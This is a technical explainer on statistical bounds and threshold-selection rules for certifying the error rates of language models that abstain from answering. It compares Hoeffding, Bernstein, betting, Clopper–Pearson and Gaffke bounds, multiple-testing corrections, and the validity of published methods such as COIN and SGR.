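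They also tested the normal approximation from introductory statistics, which is R̂ + 1.28·σ̂/√n for a delta of 0.10. This bound should be at or above the true average at least 90% of the time, but it often fell short of that, especially when the true average was small and the sample was not large. For example, at a true error rate of 0.001, about 90% of samples of 100 contain no errors. R̂ and σ̂ are then both zero, so the upper bound is also zero, which is below the true rate. The bound therefore fails at least 90% of the time, when it should fail at most 10% of the time. Even with 1,000 examples, 37% of samples have no errors.

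From the same simulations, Bates and colleagues suggest calibration sets of about 1,000 examples for a tolerance of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and 10,000 for 0.001, to get a bound within 10% of the true risk. These sizes are realistic for graded losses that vary little. For 0/1 losses, the binomial distribution implies roughly 1,500, 16,000 and 160,000 examples under the same criterion, so the suggested sizes are too small at the stricter tolerances. Far fewer examples are enough if the model's risk is well below the tolerance, as with the 299 error-free examples for a 1% limit.

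In their audit, Zhou and Wang drew 200 samples of 200 examples each, with a true error rate of 0.1, and computed each bound with delta at 0.05. The average bound was 0.187 for simple Hoeffding, 0.156 for betting and 0.143 for Clopper–Pearson. A user with a tolerance of 0.15 would typically reject this model using the Hoeffding or betting bound but accept it using Clopper–Pearson.

### Why Hoeffding can be tighter than Bernstein

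Kotte compared three bounds on language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, in 716 configurations of model, dataset, uncertainty score and tolerance (0.05 to 0.20). The Hoeffding bound certified a threshold in 51 configurations, empirical Bernstein in 72 and a betting test in 80. Each method certified every configuration that the previous one did. Almost all the gains were in the 88 configurations whose losses had a variance below 0.1. The counts there were 47, 65 and 72. In the other 628, no method certified more than 8.

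The order changed at looser tolerances. With alpha at 0.30, the Hoeffding bound certified 42 of 179 configurations, the betting bound 41 and the Bernstein bound 35. With alpha at 0.40, they certified 57, 55 and 48 respectively.

The two formulas explain the reversal. Kotte's Hoeffding margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Bernstein's middle term equals this margin when σ̂ is 1/2, the largest standard deviation that losses between 0 and 1 can have in the long run. Bernstein's last term then makes it the looser bound, so Bernstein is tighter only if σ̂ is far enough below 1/2 to offset that term. For 0/1 losses the variance is R̂(1 − R̂), which grows as the error rate approaches one half. A strict tolerance admits only thresholds with low error rates, and so with low variance. A loose tolerance also admits thresholds with error rates of 20% or 30%, where the variance is close to its maximum.

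With 400 released answers and delta at 0.10, Bernstein is tighter than Hoeffding when the observed error rate is below about 15%. This crossover rises with sample size, because Bernstein's last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n and Hoeffding's margin only in proportion to 1/√n. With fewer than 35 released answers, Bernstein's last term alone is larger than Hoeffding's margin, so Bernstein is looser whatever the variance.

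The reversal therefore reflects the constants in one formula, not an advantage from ignoring the variance. Kotte also notes that Hoeffding–Bentkus is at least as tight as Hoeffding at every tolerance. In pooled runs it certified 479 configurations, 6 of which exceeded their limit on test data. Over five random splits the betting test certified 409, 1 of which exceeded its limit. Both violation rates are far below the permitted 10%. Kotte's betting test is cautious because it computes the final wealth under 22 orderings of the data and uses the smallest, so the 80 certifications probably understate what betting can do.

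### A 2005 conjecture, proved in 2026

The advice to use betting for graded losses dates from 2021, and it now has a strong competitor. Norbert Gaffke proposed a test in 2005 that leads to the following bound:

1. Add one imaginary loss of 1 to the n observed losses.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that sum to 1, with every possible division equally likely.
3. Compute the weighted average of the losses.
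4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The bound is the value that the weighted average stays at or below in a fraction 1 − δ of the draws.

Gaffke conjectured that the test was valid, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in July 2026 for independent observations. For 0/1 losses, the bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound, so it is 0.060 for 50 errors in 1,000. When every loss is 0.05, it is 0.052, which matches the betting bound to three decimal places.

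*Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gaffke's p-value is never larger than the one from betting a constant stake, even if the best stake is chosen in hindsight. It also proves that with large samples Gaffke's interval is as narrow as the one from the normal approximation. "Inadmissible" means that another valid test is never worse and sometimes better. For more than two observations, though, the paper's improved test differs from Gaffke's only on exceptional samples, so it doesn't yet give a usefully tighter bound. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) shows that no valid bound that ranks samples in the same order can improve on Gaffke's.

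In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) compared Gaffke's intervals with the betting intervals on samples of 5 to 30 losses that could be 0, 1/2 or 1. Gaffke's two-sided 95% intervals were 17% to 20% shorter on average. The normal approximation gave even shorter intervals, but for some distributions they contained the true average only 6% of the time with 5 examples and 31% of the time with 30. Abraham's software computes Gaffke's interval in under a millisecond.

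One reason to keep the alternatives to Gaffke's bound is that examples may be dependent. The proof of Gaffke's bound requires full independence, while betting requires only that each loss has the right average given the earlier ones. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) gives a closed-form interval that also allows some dependence, but Ming and colleagues prove that this interval always contains Gaffke's.

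### Losses without a maximum

When losses have no maximum, a rule for computing an upper confidence bound that is valid for every distribution with a finite average must return infinity with probability at least 1 − δ. Bates and colleagues base this impossibility result on a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage.

Suppose a system gains a one-in-a-million failure with a loss of 10 million. Its true risk rises by 10, but 99.9% of samples of 1,000 examples contain no such failure and look the same as before. To remain valid, an upper bound would have to be at least 10 on nearly all the samples where it was valid before. The rare loss could just as easily be 10 billion, so no finite bound is safe. The argument fails when losses are between 0 and 1, because a one-in-a-million event can't raise the average by more than a millionth. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) makes the same point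 formally by noting that bounded variables violate one of the theorem's conditions.

To get a finite bound, Bates and colleagues use an inequality of Pinelis and Utev, which requires a limit c on the ratio of the losses' standard deviation to their average. The bound is the largest R for which

exp( −(n/(c² + 1)) × [ 1 + (R̂/R)·ln( R̂/(eR) ) ] ) ≥ δ.

With 1,000 examples and delta at 0.10, the bound is about 10% above the sample average if c is 1 and 48% above if c is 5. Operators rarely know c. When Bates and colleagues estimated it from the sample, the bound kept its promised coverage in their simulations, while the normal approximation's coverage fell far short for losses with frequent extreme values. But estimating c brings back the original problem, because a sample without the rare loss also gives too low an estimate of c. Capping the loss restores the guarantee, but only for the capped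 loss.

### Getting more from unlabelled examples

Labels are often the expensive part of calibration, while questions and model answers are nearly free. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a second source of labels, such as another model's guess at the right answer, to tighten the bound. The guesses give an imputed loss for every example. The estimate of the risk is then

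(average imputed loss on the N unlabelled examples) + (average of true loss minus imputed loss on the n labelled ones).

The second part corrects the first. If the guesses are too generous by 3 percentage points on average, the labelled examples show the same 3-point gap, and the correction adds it back. The estimate is therefore right on average, however bad the guesses are.

The precision of the estimate does depend on how accurate the imputed losses are. When N is very large, the variance of the estimate is close to the variance of the difference between true and imputed losses, divided by n. In the running example, a 5% error rate gives the true losses a variance of 0.0475. If the imputed loss is wrong on 1% of answers, equally often in each direction, the difference has a variance of 0.01, which is like having almost five times as many labels. If it is wrong on 10% of answers, the variance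 is 0.10, and the operator would do better to ignore the unlabelled data.

To get a bound that is valid at any sample size, Einbinder and colleagues attach an equal share of the unlabelled examples to each labelled one. This produces n independent numbers whose average is the estimate. The betting bound must be adjusted because these numbers range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. For 0/1 losses they offer a second method, which uses the fact that the true risk is at most the imputed risk plus the chance that an example is wrong but has an imputed loss of 0. Both terms are proportions, so Clopper–Pearson applies to each, with delta split between them. When labels are scarce, they give most of delta to the second proportion, for example 0.09 out of 0.10.

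They tested both methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The system returned a set of possible labels for each image, and the loss was 1 if the right label was missing. An image classifier with an accuracy of about 81% supplied the guesses. With few labels, the Clopper–Pearson version did better than both labelled data alone and betting, but betting overtook it as the number of labels grew. Treating the guesses as true labels broke the guarantee, because in this set-up the imputed loss was never higher than the true one. A version with the normal approximation was less conservative, but with 130 labelled images it missed the target in 18% of trials, more than the permitted 10%.

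## When is it safe to take the largest threshold whose bound stays under the tolerance?

Every bound so far holds for one threshold that the operator fixed before looking at the labels. In practice, operators compute the bound at many thresholds and keep the largest threshold whose bound stays under the tolerance, because it releases the most answers. The chosen threshold then depends on the calibration data, and a bound that holds 90% of the time at each threshold can hold much less often at the chosen one.

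Suppose 20 candidate thresholds all have a true risk just above the tolerance, and the operator tests each at a level of 0.10. Each threshold then has up to a 10% chance of wrongly passing. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance could reach 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Real thresholds share data, so their tests tend to give the same result. A threshold that releases 420 answers has 400 of them in common with one that releases 400. This overlap lowers the 88%, but can still leave it well above delta. Suppose the uncertainty score is pure noise and the model's error rate is just above 10% at every threshold. The operator sorts the calibration answers by score and runs the exact binomial test at each one, with alpha and delta both at 0.10. A threshold can first pass at 22 answers, if all of them are right, which happens in 9.8% of samples. With one error it takes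 38 answers to pass, and with two errors it takes 52. By the 91st answer, at least one threshold has passed in 23% of samples, and the figure keeps rising as the scan continues. With enough data, and a risk close enough to the tolerance, it approaches 100%.

### Choosing on the observed error rate alone

The overruns of 49% to 73% that Zhou and Wang found for thresholds chosen without a bound were at a 5% tolerance, and their audit also covered looser ones. In their simulation, wrong answers had scores that were 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than those of right answers, so the score was informative but imperfect. They checked each threshold on 5,000 new examples, with 100 repetitions per setting, and found these shares of trials over the limit:

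| Error rate with nothing withheld | Tolerance 5% | Tolerance 10% | Tolerance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 9% | 0% |
| 30% | 73% | 63% | 59% |
| 50% | 70% | 58% | 54% |

The zero occurs because a model that is wrong 10% of the time can safely release everything when the tolerance is 20%, so the search has almost no unsafe threshold to find. In most of the other settings, more than half of the trials exceeded the tolerance. Even without a search, a single threshold whose true risk is slightly above the tolerance would look acceptable about half the time, because there is no margin for chance, and the search makes this worse.

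On real data, the same rule exceeded its limit in 20% to 68% of random splits for machine sounds and 34% to 52% for AI-generated images. These figures are harder to interpret than the simulated ones. In the 68% case, the rule accepted only 3.3% of clips on average, or about 23 of the 700 test clips. With so few accepted clips, a threshold whose true risk was exactly at the 20% limit would appear to exceed it about half the time.

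The average overshoot is bounded. For a loss between 0 and 1 averaged over all inputs, Angelopoulos analyses the rule that picks, from a fixed grid, the most permissive threshold whose observed risk is at most alpha. With 1,000 examples and at least one candidate that never incurs a loss, the expected risk is at most 6.9 percentage points above alpha for 21 candidates and at most 8.3 points above it for 1,001. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also derives an excess that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and shows that removing it generally requires further assumptions. Both results concern the average over calibration sets, so they don't give the stronger guarantee that the risk stays within alpha with probability at least 1 − delta.

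### Two rules that sound alike

Adding a confidence bound supplies the missing margin, but the operator still has to decide how to search. Papers often blur two rules:

- **Rule A** takes the largest threshold whose bound is within the tolerance, whatever happens at smaller thresholds.
- **Rule B** takes the largest threshold such that its bound, and the bound at every smaller candidate, is within the tolerance.

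They can give very different answers. Here are invented counts from the 1,000 calibration questions, with exact binomial bounds on selective risk at a delta of 0.10:

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed selective risk | Upper bound | Within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 28 | 7.0% | 0.089 | Yes |
| Middle | 500 | 48 | 9.6% | 0.115 | No |
| High | 700 | 55 | 7.9% | 0.093 | Yes |

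Rule A picks the high threshold and releases 700 answers. Rule B stops at the low threshold and releases 400, because the middle threshold's bound exceeds the tolerance. The high threshold may well be safe, but a bound that holds 90% of the time at each threshold doesn't give 90% confidence in rule A's choice.

In the noise example, rule A makes a false acceptance in at least 23% of samples. If rule B's candidates start at the threshold that releases 22 answers, rule B can make a false acceptance only if that first test passes, which happens in 9.8% of samples.

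### Why rule B is safe when the risk never falls

Bates and colleagues proved that rule B's guarantee holds if the true risk never falls as the threshold rises. They stated the result for sets of possible answers, where a larger parameter is safer, so the directions here are reversed. Their version of the rule requires each bound to be strictly below alpha. They also assume that the risk changes continuously with the threshold and that at least one threshold is safe.

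Let λ* be the largest threshold whose true risk is at most alpha. The operator doesn't know λ*, but it is a fixed number that depends on the population and not on the calibration sample. If the risk exceeds alpha at some larger threshold, continuity makes the risk at λ* exactly alpha. If it never exceeds alpha, every choice is safe and there is nothing to prove. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

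1. Suppose rule B picks an unsafe threshold λ̂, so that R(λ̂) > α. Because the risk never falls, every threshold up to λ* is safe, so λ̂ must be larger than λ*.
2. Rule B picks λ̂ only if the bound is below alpha at every smaller threshold. One of these is λ*, so R⁺(λ*) < α = R(λ*).
3. The bound at λ* is therefore below the true risk at λ*. Since λ* is a single fixed threshold, this happens with probability at most delta.

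So the probability that rule B picks an unsafe threshold is at most delta, however many thresholds the operator examines. This holds even if all the other bounds are wrong, because rule B can pick an unsafe threshold only if the bound at λ* fails.

The second step doesn't work for rule A, which can accept λ̂ even if the bound at λ* is above alpha. Requiring that the risk never falls doesn't fix this. In the noise example, the risk is constant, so it satisfies the theorem's condition, but rule A still fails far more often than delta allows.

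The first step fails if the risk can fall as the threshold rises. In the table, the true risk could be above alpha at the middle threshold and below it at the high one, so the middle threshold would be unsafe but smaller than λ*. Bates and colleagues say that without monotone risk they would need a bound that holds at all thresholds simultaneously. Rule B needs less than that when the operator fixes a finite list of candidates in advance, as the proof for fixed-sequence testing shows.

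### When the two rules agree

For the rate of wrong answers per question asked, the two rules pick the same threshold under Hoeffding's bound. In any sample, the observed rate never falls as the threshold rises, and the margin is the same at every threshold, so the bound never falls either. If it is below alpha at one threshold, it is below alpha at all smaller ones, and both rules reduce to

λ̂ = the largest λ with R̂(λ) < α − √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ).

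In the running example, with 1,000 questions and alpha and delta both at 0.10, the operator sorts the answers by score, counts the wrong ones until the 67th, and sets the threshold just below that answer's score. The sharper Hoeffding bound and the exact binomial bound work the same way for this rate, because they also depend only on the number of errors.

A bound that uses the spread of the losses can fall even when the average loss rises. Suppose an operator has 100 calibration examples, every released answer has a loss of 0.3, and a withheld answer has a loss of 0. With delta at 0.10, the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.375 when the system releases 99 answers and 0.371 when it releases all 100. Releasing the last answer raises the average loss slightly but reduces the spread to zero, which lowers the bound by more than the higher average raises it. With a tolerance between the two values,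 rule A and rule B would choose different thresholds, even though the risk never falls as the system releases more answers.

For selective risk, the rules can disagree under any of these bounds, because each additional right answer lowers the bound and each additional wrong one raises it. The jumps are large when the system has released few answers. If the first 22 are all right, the exact binomial bound at a delta of 0.10 is 0.099. If the 23rd is wrong, the bound rises to 0.159, and it doesn't return to 0.10 until the system has released 38 answers in total with no further error.

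True selective risk can also fall as the threshold rises. A language model may be confidently wrong about a common misconception, so the answers with the lowest uncertainty scores can include a cluster of errors. Releasing more answers then lowers the error rate. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) allows for this by assuming only that the population risk is approximately monotone, but its analysis is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the calibration set grows without limit.

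### What COIN's formula and prose each promise

The distinction matters for the COIN method for question answering because its formula uses rule B while its prose describes rule A. The formula requires the bound to be within the limit at the chosen threshold and at every smaller one. The introduction and the section on implementation, for example, describe the method as finding the largest threshold whose bound stays below the limit. To justify the choice, Wang, Duan and colleagues call the selective risk "typically non-decreasing" in the threshold and say that the method avoids corrections for multiple testing such as Bonferroni's, which divides delta among the candidates.

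If the method follows the formula, its guarantee holds for candidate thresholds fixed in advance, without any appeal to typical behaviour. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* uses the same formula for image classifiers, with the direction reversed, because accuracy might not be monotone in the threshold.

If the method is what the prose describes, the guarantee doesn't follow, because each bound holds at level delta for its own threshold and nothing corrects for searching over thresholds. Even an exactly monotone risk would not be enough, as the noise example shows. The guarantee would hold if the *bound* were monotone in every sample, but the bound on selective risk isn't.

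The practical difference between the rules depends on the uncertainty score. If the true risk climbs steeply past the tolerance, thresholds well above the crossing point have almost no chance of passing, so rule A has few unsafe thresholds that it could select by chance. It has many if the risk stays near the tolerance over a long range of thresholds. A good score therefore makes rule A less dangerous, but the operator would have to verify that the score is good enough, and the guarantee is supposed to hold even if the score is useless.

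Wang, Ye and colleagues, several of whom also worked on COIN, have since found a related problem in LEC, another of their methods. LEC picks the largest threshold at which a running total is at most −1, where each wrong release adds 1 − alpha and each right one subtracts alpha. This is rule A with a small fixed buffer in place of a confidence bound. LEC aims only for the weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, but they constructed an example with independent, identically distributed data in which LEC fails to meet even that guarantee.

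The replacement procedure starts from a threshold already certified as safe on separate data, then searches a limited number of scores above it. The limit depends on how much room the starting threshold leaves below alpha. If alpha is 0.10 and the starting threshold releases 40% of questions with a 5% error rate among them, then with 1,000 calibration questions the search can cover the next 20 scores.

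### When the smallest threshold releases almost nothing

Rule B usually certifies nothing if every calibration score is a candidate threshold. The smallest threshold releases one answer, and even if that answer is right, the exact binomial bound at COIN's delta of 0.05 is 0.95. That is above any useful tolerance, so rule B fails at its first candidate. A threshold below all the scores would also fail, because it releases no answers and its bound is 1.

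Yet COIN reports useful thresholds. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, a 14-billion-parameter model kept 85% of its right answers at an error limit of 15%. The default score there comes from the model's probabilities for the answer options, so exact ties should be rare. This suggests that the experiments used rule A, or started from a threshold that already released a reasonable number of answers. At that limit, the first candidate would need at least 19 answers to pass, even if all were right.

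The formula can still work when many scores are tied. On TriviaQA, whose questions are open-ended, the score measures disagreement among ten sampled responses, so it is zero whenever all ten have the same meaning. The smallest threshold could then release hundreds of answers, enough for a meaningful first test.

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem in their image-classification experiment by dropping every threshold that releases fewer than 25 answers. With their alpha of 0.15 and delta of 0.10, a threshold that releases 25 answers passes only if at most one is wrong.

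Starting later doesn't remove the difficulty if every individual score is still a candidate. Suppose the true error rate among the most confident answers is 2%, the tolerance is 10%, and rule B starts at 22 answers. The chance of at least one error among the first 37 answers is 53%. Any such error makes rule B either fail at the start or stop before the 37th answer, even if thresholds that release hundreds of answers would pass easily. To be useful, rule B needs a sensible starting point and well-spaced candidates, both chosen without looking at the labels.

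### An algorithm that matches neither proof

Dong and Shinnou (2026) face the same choice in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their main theorem is correct. It covers rule A when the list of K thresholds is fixed in advance and each bound is computed at level delta/K.

Their implementation differs from the theorem. They say they use fixed-sequence testing at the full level delta because the risk is nearly monotone. They describe the risk as tending to decrease with the threshold, although in their set-up a larger threshold releases more uncertain answers. Their printed algorithm also doesn't stop at the first failure, as fixed-sequence testing requires. It computes the bound at level delta for every calibration score, from the smallest up, and sets the threshold to the largest score whose bound is within the limit. This is rule A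 without a correction for the search, and neither the theorem nor the fixed-sequence argument covers it. If the algorithm did stop at the first failure, it would usually halt at the first answer, for the same reason as COIN's formula.

Dong and Shinnou report average error rates below the limit in most of their experiments, which used seven models and 100 random splits of each dataset. These averages don't show how many splits exceeded the limit. At one of the strictest settings, a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, the exact binomial bound gave the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14, the error rate on test data averaged 5.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the rates were roughly normally distributed, about ten of the 14 exceeded the limit. That would be 10% of all splits, twice the 5% allowed by COIN's delta of 0.05. However, the thresholds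 released only about 4% of test questions, so some of these overruns may be measurement noise.

A correct procedure can produce a similar pattern, because the guarantee counts a calibration set that yields no threshold as a success. If a model is unsafe at every threshold, a valid method will rarely return one, but every threshold it does return will be unsafe. Wang, Ye and colleagues likewise warn that their own guarantee doesn't give a confidence level for the cases that pass.

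Either of two changes would give Dong and Shinnou's algorithm a proven guarantee. The first is to fix the thresholds in advance and test each at a stricter level, as in their theorem. The second is to apply rule B to a fixed list that starts at a threshold with enough released answers. Kotte takes the second approach for the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds, scanning a fixed grid of 200 thresholds and stopping at the first failure. Kotte also notes that the guarantee doesn't require the risk to be monotone.

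## What does it cost to correct for testing every threshold?

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, makes every test stricter. The operator fixes N candidate thresholds before looking at the labels and certifies only those with a p-value of at most δ/N. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of certifying at least one unsafe threshold, at or below δ. It makes rule A safe, so the operator can take the largest certified threshold even if some smaller ones failed their tests.

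The proof uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. (Adding the chances counts any overlap more than once, so the sum can only be too large.) If U of the N candidates are unsafe, each has a chance of at most δ/N of passing, so

P( at least one false acceptance ) ≤ U × δ/N ≤ δ.

The tests don't need to be independent, which matters because neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) uses the same short proof to decide when to trust a fast database search, with binomial p-values computed only on the accepted queries. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the operator can choose among the certified candidates however they like, even by comparing them on the same calibration data.

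The three invented thresholds released 400, 500 and 700 answers, of which 28, 48 and 55 were wrong. Their exact binomial p-values against a 10% tolerance are 0.023, 0.42 and 0.031. With three candidates and a delta of 0.10, each test uses a level of 0.10/3, or about 0.033. The first and third thresholds pass, so the operator can release 700 answers, whereas rule B stops at 400 answers.

Adding a fourth candidate that releases all 1,000 answers, 150 of them wrong, lowers the level to 0.025, and the threshold that releases 700 answers no longer passes. A procedure that Sture Holm published in 1979 recovers it. Holm's procedure tests the smallest p-value at δ/N, the next at δ/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.023 passes at 0.025, 0.031 (the threshold that releases 700 answers) passes at 0.033, and 0.42 fails at 0.05.

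The probability that Holm's procedure certifies any unsafe candidate is at most δ. Suppose U candidates are unsafe, and consider the first of them to be certified. All U were still uncertified just before that step, so the level was at most δ/U. A false acceptance therefore requires at least one of the U unsafe candidates to have a p-value of at most δ/U, and by the union bound this has probability at most δ. Holm's procedure certifies every candidate that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, but it gains little when few candidates pass.

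### The price in wrong answers

With Bonferroni's correction, Hoeffding's margin becomes √( ln(N/δ)/(2n) ). Here is the cost in the running example, with alpha and delta both at 0.10. The middle columns count wrong answers among all 1,000 questions, and the last column counts them among 400 released answers:

| Candidates | Hoeffding margin, 1,000 questions | Errors allowed in 1,000, simple Hoeffding | Errors allowed in 1,000, exact binomial | Errors allowed in 400 released, exact binomial |
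|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 66 | 87 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 48 | 75 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 41 | 71 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.068 | 32 | 66 | 19 |

The bound depends on the number of candidate thresholds only through a logarithm, so going from 100 thresholds to 1,000 raises it less than going from 1 to 20. With the exact binomial bound, an operator can test 1,000 thresholds and still allow 66 errors, as many as with the simple Hoeffding bound and a single threshold.

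Still, the correction requires considerably more data. Keeping the margin at 0.034 takes about 2,300 examples for 20 candidates and 3,000 for 100. With ten candidates, the Hoeffding margin is the same as if the operator had picked one threshold on half of the calibration set and tested it on the other half at the full delta.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary mostly because results at different thresholds are correlated. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true risk just above the tolerance, and each has a 0.5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the family-wise error rate would be 9.5%, close to the 10% allowed. If all 20 always passed or failed together, it would be 0.5%. Real thresholds fall in between, and the closer together they are, the stricter the correction is than it needs to be. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies when language models should decline to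 answer, calls the correction conservative for this reason. A coarse grid of well-spaced thresholds therefore usually does better than a fine one.

The number of candidates grows quickly when a system has more than one threshold. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) describes a version with two thresholds and divides the failure probability among all pairs of candidate values. With 100 values for each threshold, there are 10,000 pairs, and the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 questions would be 0.076.

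### Searching in ten steps

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried to avoid paying for every threshold by testing only a few. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), is a binary search. With a larger threshold releasing more answers, it works as follows:

1. Sort the m calibration answers by uncertainty score, and set k to log₂(m), rounded up.
2. Test the threshold that releases the more confident half of the answers. Compute the exact binomial bound on its selective risk at level δ/k.
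3. If the bound is below the tolerance, move to a larger threshold, halfway to the largest one still in play. Otherwise move halfway towards the smallest.
4. Repeat until the search has made k tests, then return the last threshold and its bound.

For 1,000 answers, k is 10 and each test runs at a level of 0.01. A threshold that releases 400 answers can then pass with up to 26 errors, compared with 19 if the operator corrects for all 1,000 scores.

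The search assumes that if one threshold fails, all larger ones would too, so it stops at the first failure. In the invented example, the first threshold tested releases 500 answers and fails, so the search would never reach the one that releases 700.

A threshold can also fail just because it releases too few answers. Suppose a model gets all 600 calibration answers right, the tolerance is 1% and delta is 0.10. A threshold that releases all 600 would pass, with a bound of 0.8%. But SGR starts with a threshold that releases 300, which fails because the bound is 1.5% even with no errors. It then tries thresholds that release fewer and fewer answers, and ends with one that releases a single answer and has a bound of 99%.

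The printed algorithm can return a threshold that failed its test, as in this last case. The theorem concerns the bound returned with the threshold, and that bound can exceed the tolerance. Operators should therefore check the returned bound against the tolerance, or keep the largest threshold that passed.

These two flaws may explain some odd results that Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*. They ran SGR with a 5% tolerance and a delta of 0.2 on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems. One model got only 0.6% of the problems wrong, yet SGR released about 1% of its answers. If 130 of the problems had been used for calibration, the first test would have covered 65 answers, too few to certify a 5% error rate even with no errors. On hard mathematics problems, SGR released 1.2% of the same model's answers, and 11.3%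 of those were wrong on average, which could happen if the search returned thresholds that had failed.

SGR did better with 1,000 calibration examples and a tolerance of 10%. It released 73% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, with an average error rate of 7.7%. Huang and colleagues' own method released 80% with an error rate just under 10%, but it limits only the average error rate over repeated draws of the data.

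### Does the union bound cover a search that reacts to the data?

In their proof, Geifman and El-Yaniv treat the threshold at each step as fixed, bound the probability of failure at that step by δ/k, and add these probabilities over the k steps. But only the first threshold is fixed in advance. The labels determine which of two thresholds the search tests second, which of four it tests third, and so on. If a bound fails with probability at most δ/k at each of two thresholds, it can fail with probability up to 2δ/k at whichever one the search picks, so the proof as written has a gap. A union bound over every threshold that the search might reach would have to cover about 1,000 thresholds instead of 10, so the search would no longer reduce the correction.

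The guarantee against false acceptance can be rescued if the true selective risk never falls as the threshold rises and the candidates don't come from the calibration set. (They could be the scores of separate, unlabelled questions.) Imagine a perfect search that passes every safe threshold it meets and fails every unsafe one. Its path depends only on the population, so it is a fixed list of at most k thresholds. The real search follows this path until its first mistake, which can take two forms:

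- It fails a safe threshold. Every later candidate is smaller and therefore also safe, so no false acceptance can follow.
- It passes an unsafe threshold. That threshold is on the fixed list, where each unsafe threshold has a chance of at most δ/k of passing.

The union bound over the fixed list then gives δ. But under the same condition, rule B is valid with every test at the full δ, so SGR makes a correction that rule B doesn't need. SGR's advantage is that it starts in the middle of the range, away from the thresholds that release almost nothing.

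If the risk can fall, that argument doesn't work, because wrongly failing a safe threshold can send the search to unsafe ones below it. SGR's guarantee may still hold in practice, but the proof doesn't establish it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats a similar problem, where a developer keeps revising a model and testing it on the same data. It lays out the possible sequences of passes and failures as a tree and divides delta among the hypotheses in the tree.

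Geifman and El-Yaniv report results for 38 combinations of image classifier, task and target error rate, and the error rate on test data was below the target in all of them. In one, the target was 2% on ImageNet, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The classifier kept about 59% of the test images, and its error rate on those was 1.9%. However, the 38 results come from only six pairings of classifier and task, so they could not reveal a failure rate of, say, 1%, which would be ten times the delta of 0.001 used in the experiments.

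In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) applied the algorithm to models that identify molecules from mass spectra by ranking candidates from a database. They used half of 17,556 test spectra for calibration, with a delta of 0.001 and a 20% limit on how often the right molecule could be missing from the top 20 candidates. Their stronger model kept 42% of the held-out spectra and missed the right molecule in 17% of those. They could not meet a 10% limit on errors in the top candidate alone.

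The held-out error rate stayed below the target in every feasible case that Jürgens and colleagues report. But the spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, so they are not independent draws from all molecules, and the result may not hold for new ones. In their appendix, they describe the binomial bound as valid for a fixed threshold, then use it to search for a threshold without addressing whether it remains valid there.

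### One bound for all thresholds at once

A uniform bound is a curve that lies above the true risk at every threshold simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator can then pick any threshold where the curve is within the tolerance, without a list of candidates. *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds* (2020) gives a bound that also holds when the scoring function was chosen from the same data, however complicated that choice was.

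Correcting for every threshold does not widen the margin when the loss is 0 or 1 and the risk is the rate of wrong answers per question asked. If each wrong answer keeps its uncertainty score and each right answer is given a score of infinity, the risk at threshold λ is the share of the population with a score of at most λ, which is a cumulative distribution function. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, bounds the error in estimating such a function at all points together. For any δ up to one half, its one-sided margin is √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ), the same as Hoeffding's margin for a single threshold.

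Selective risk doesn't have this form, because its denominator changes with the threshold. The general approach compares the calibration set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. The infinitely many thresholds can split the 2,000 scores in at most 2,001 ways, so a union bound over those splits is enough. This is Bonferroni's correction again, but with a count that depends on the amount of data instead of the grid, and the comparison with the second sample loosens the bound somewhat further.

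The constants in inequalities of this type make the bounds loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues quote an older one, due to Martin Anthony and John Shawe-Taylor, for cumulative distribution functions. For 50 errors in 1,000 questions and a delta of 0.10, it gives an upper bound of 0.125 on the error rate per question. Hoeffding's bound gives 0.118 with a correction for 1,000 thresholds and 0.084 for a single threshold.

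Angelopoulos and colleagues derived sharper constants but still found the resulting bound far too conservative. They considered a model that lists the objects in a photograph, with a limit on the false discovery rate, the average share of wrong labels among those it lists. They calculated how low the observed rate had to be to certify a given limit, and the requirement was heavily conservative until the calibration set had about 100,000 images, compared with 4,000 in their experiment. In a separate simulation with 5,000 examples and 1,000 thresholds, the uniform bound certified nothing at tolerances of 10%, 15% or 20%, while Bonferroni's correction succeeded at 20%.

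The gap was small when the tolerance was loose. With a 50% limit on false discoveries, the median photograph got five labels under either method. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that uniform bounds do worse because they have to hold even at thresholds that nobody would choose.

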